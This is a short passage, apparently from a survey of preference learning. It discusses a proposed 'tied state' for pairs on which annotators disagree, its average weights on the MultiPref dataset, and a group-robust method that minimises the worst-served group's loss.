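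Cho and colleagues propose the tied state for pairs on which people disagree. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the tied state's average weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided ones and 0.100 where most annotators called a tie. The order is right, but the differences are small. A tie also only trains the model to have no strong preference, so it can't represent two groups that want different answers. The survey describes a method called GRPO that minimises the loss of the worst-served group. This gives more weight to the labels a robust method would discount, but it requires knowing which group each label came from.
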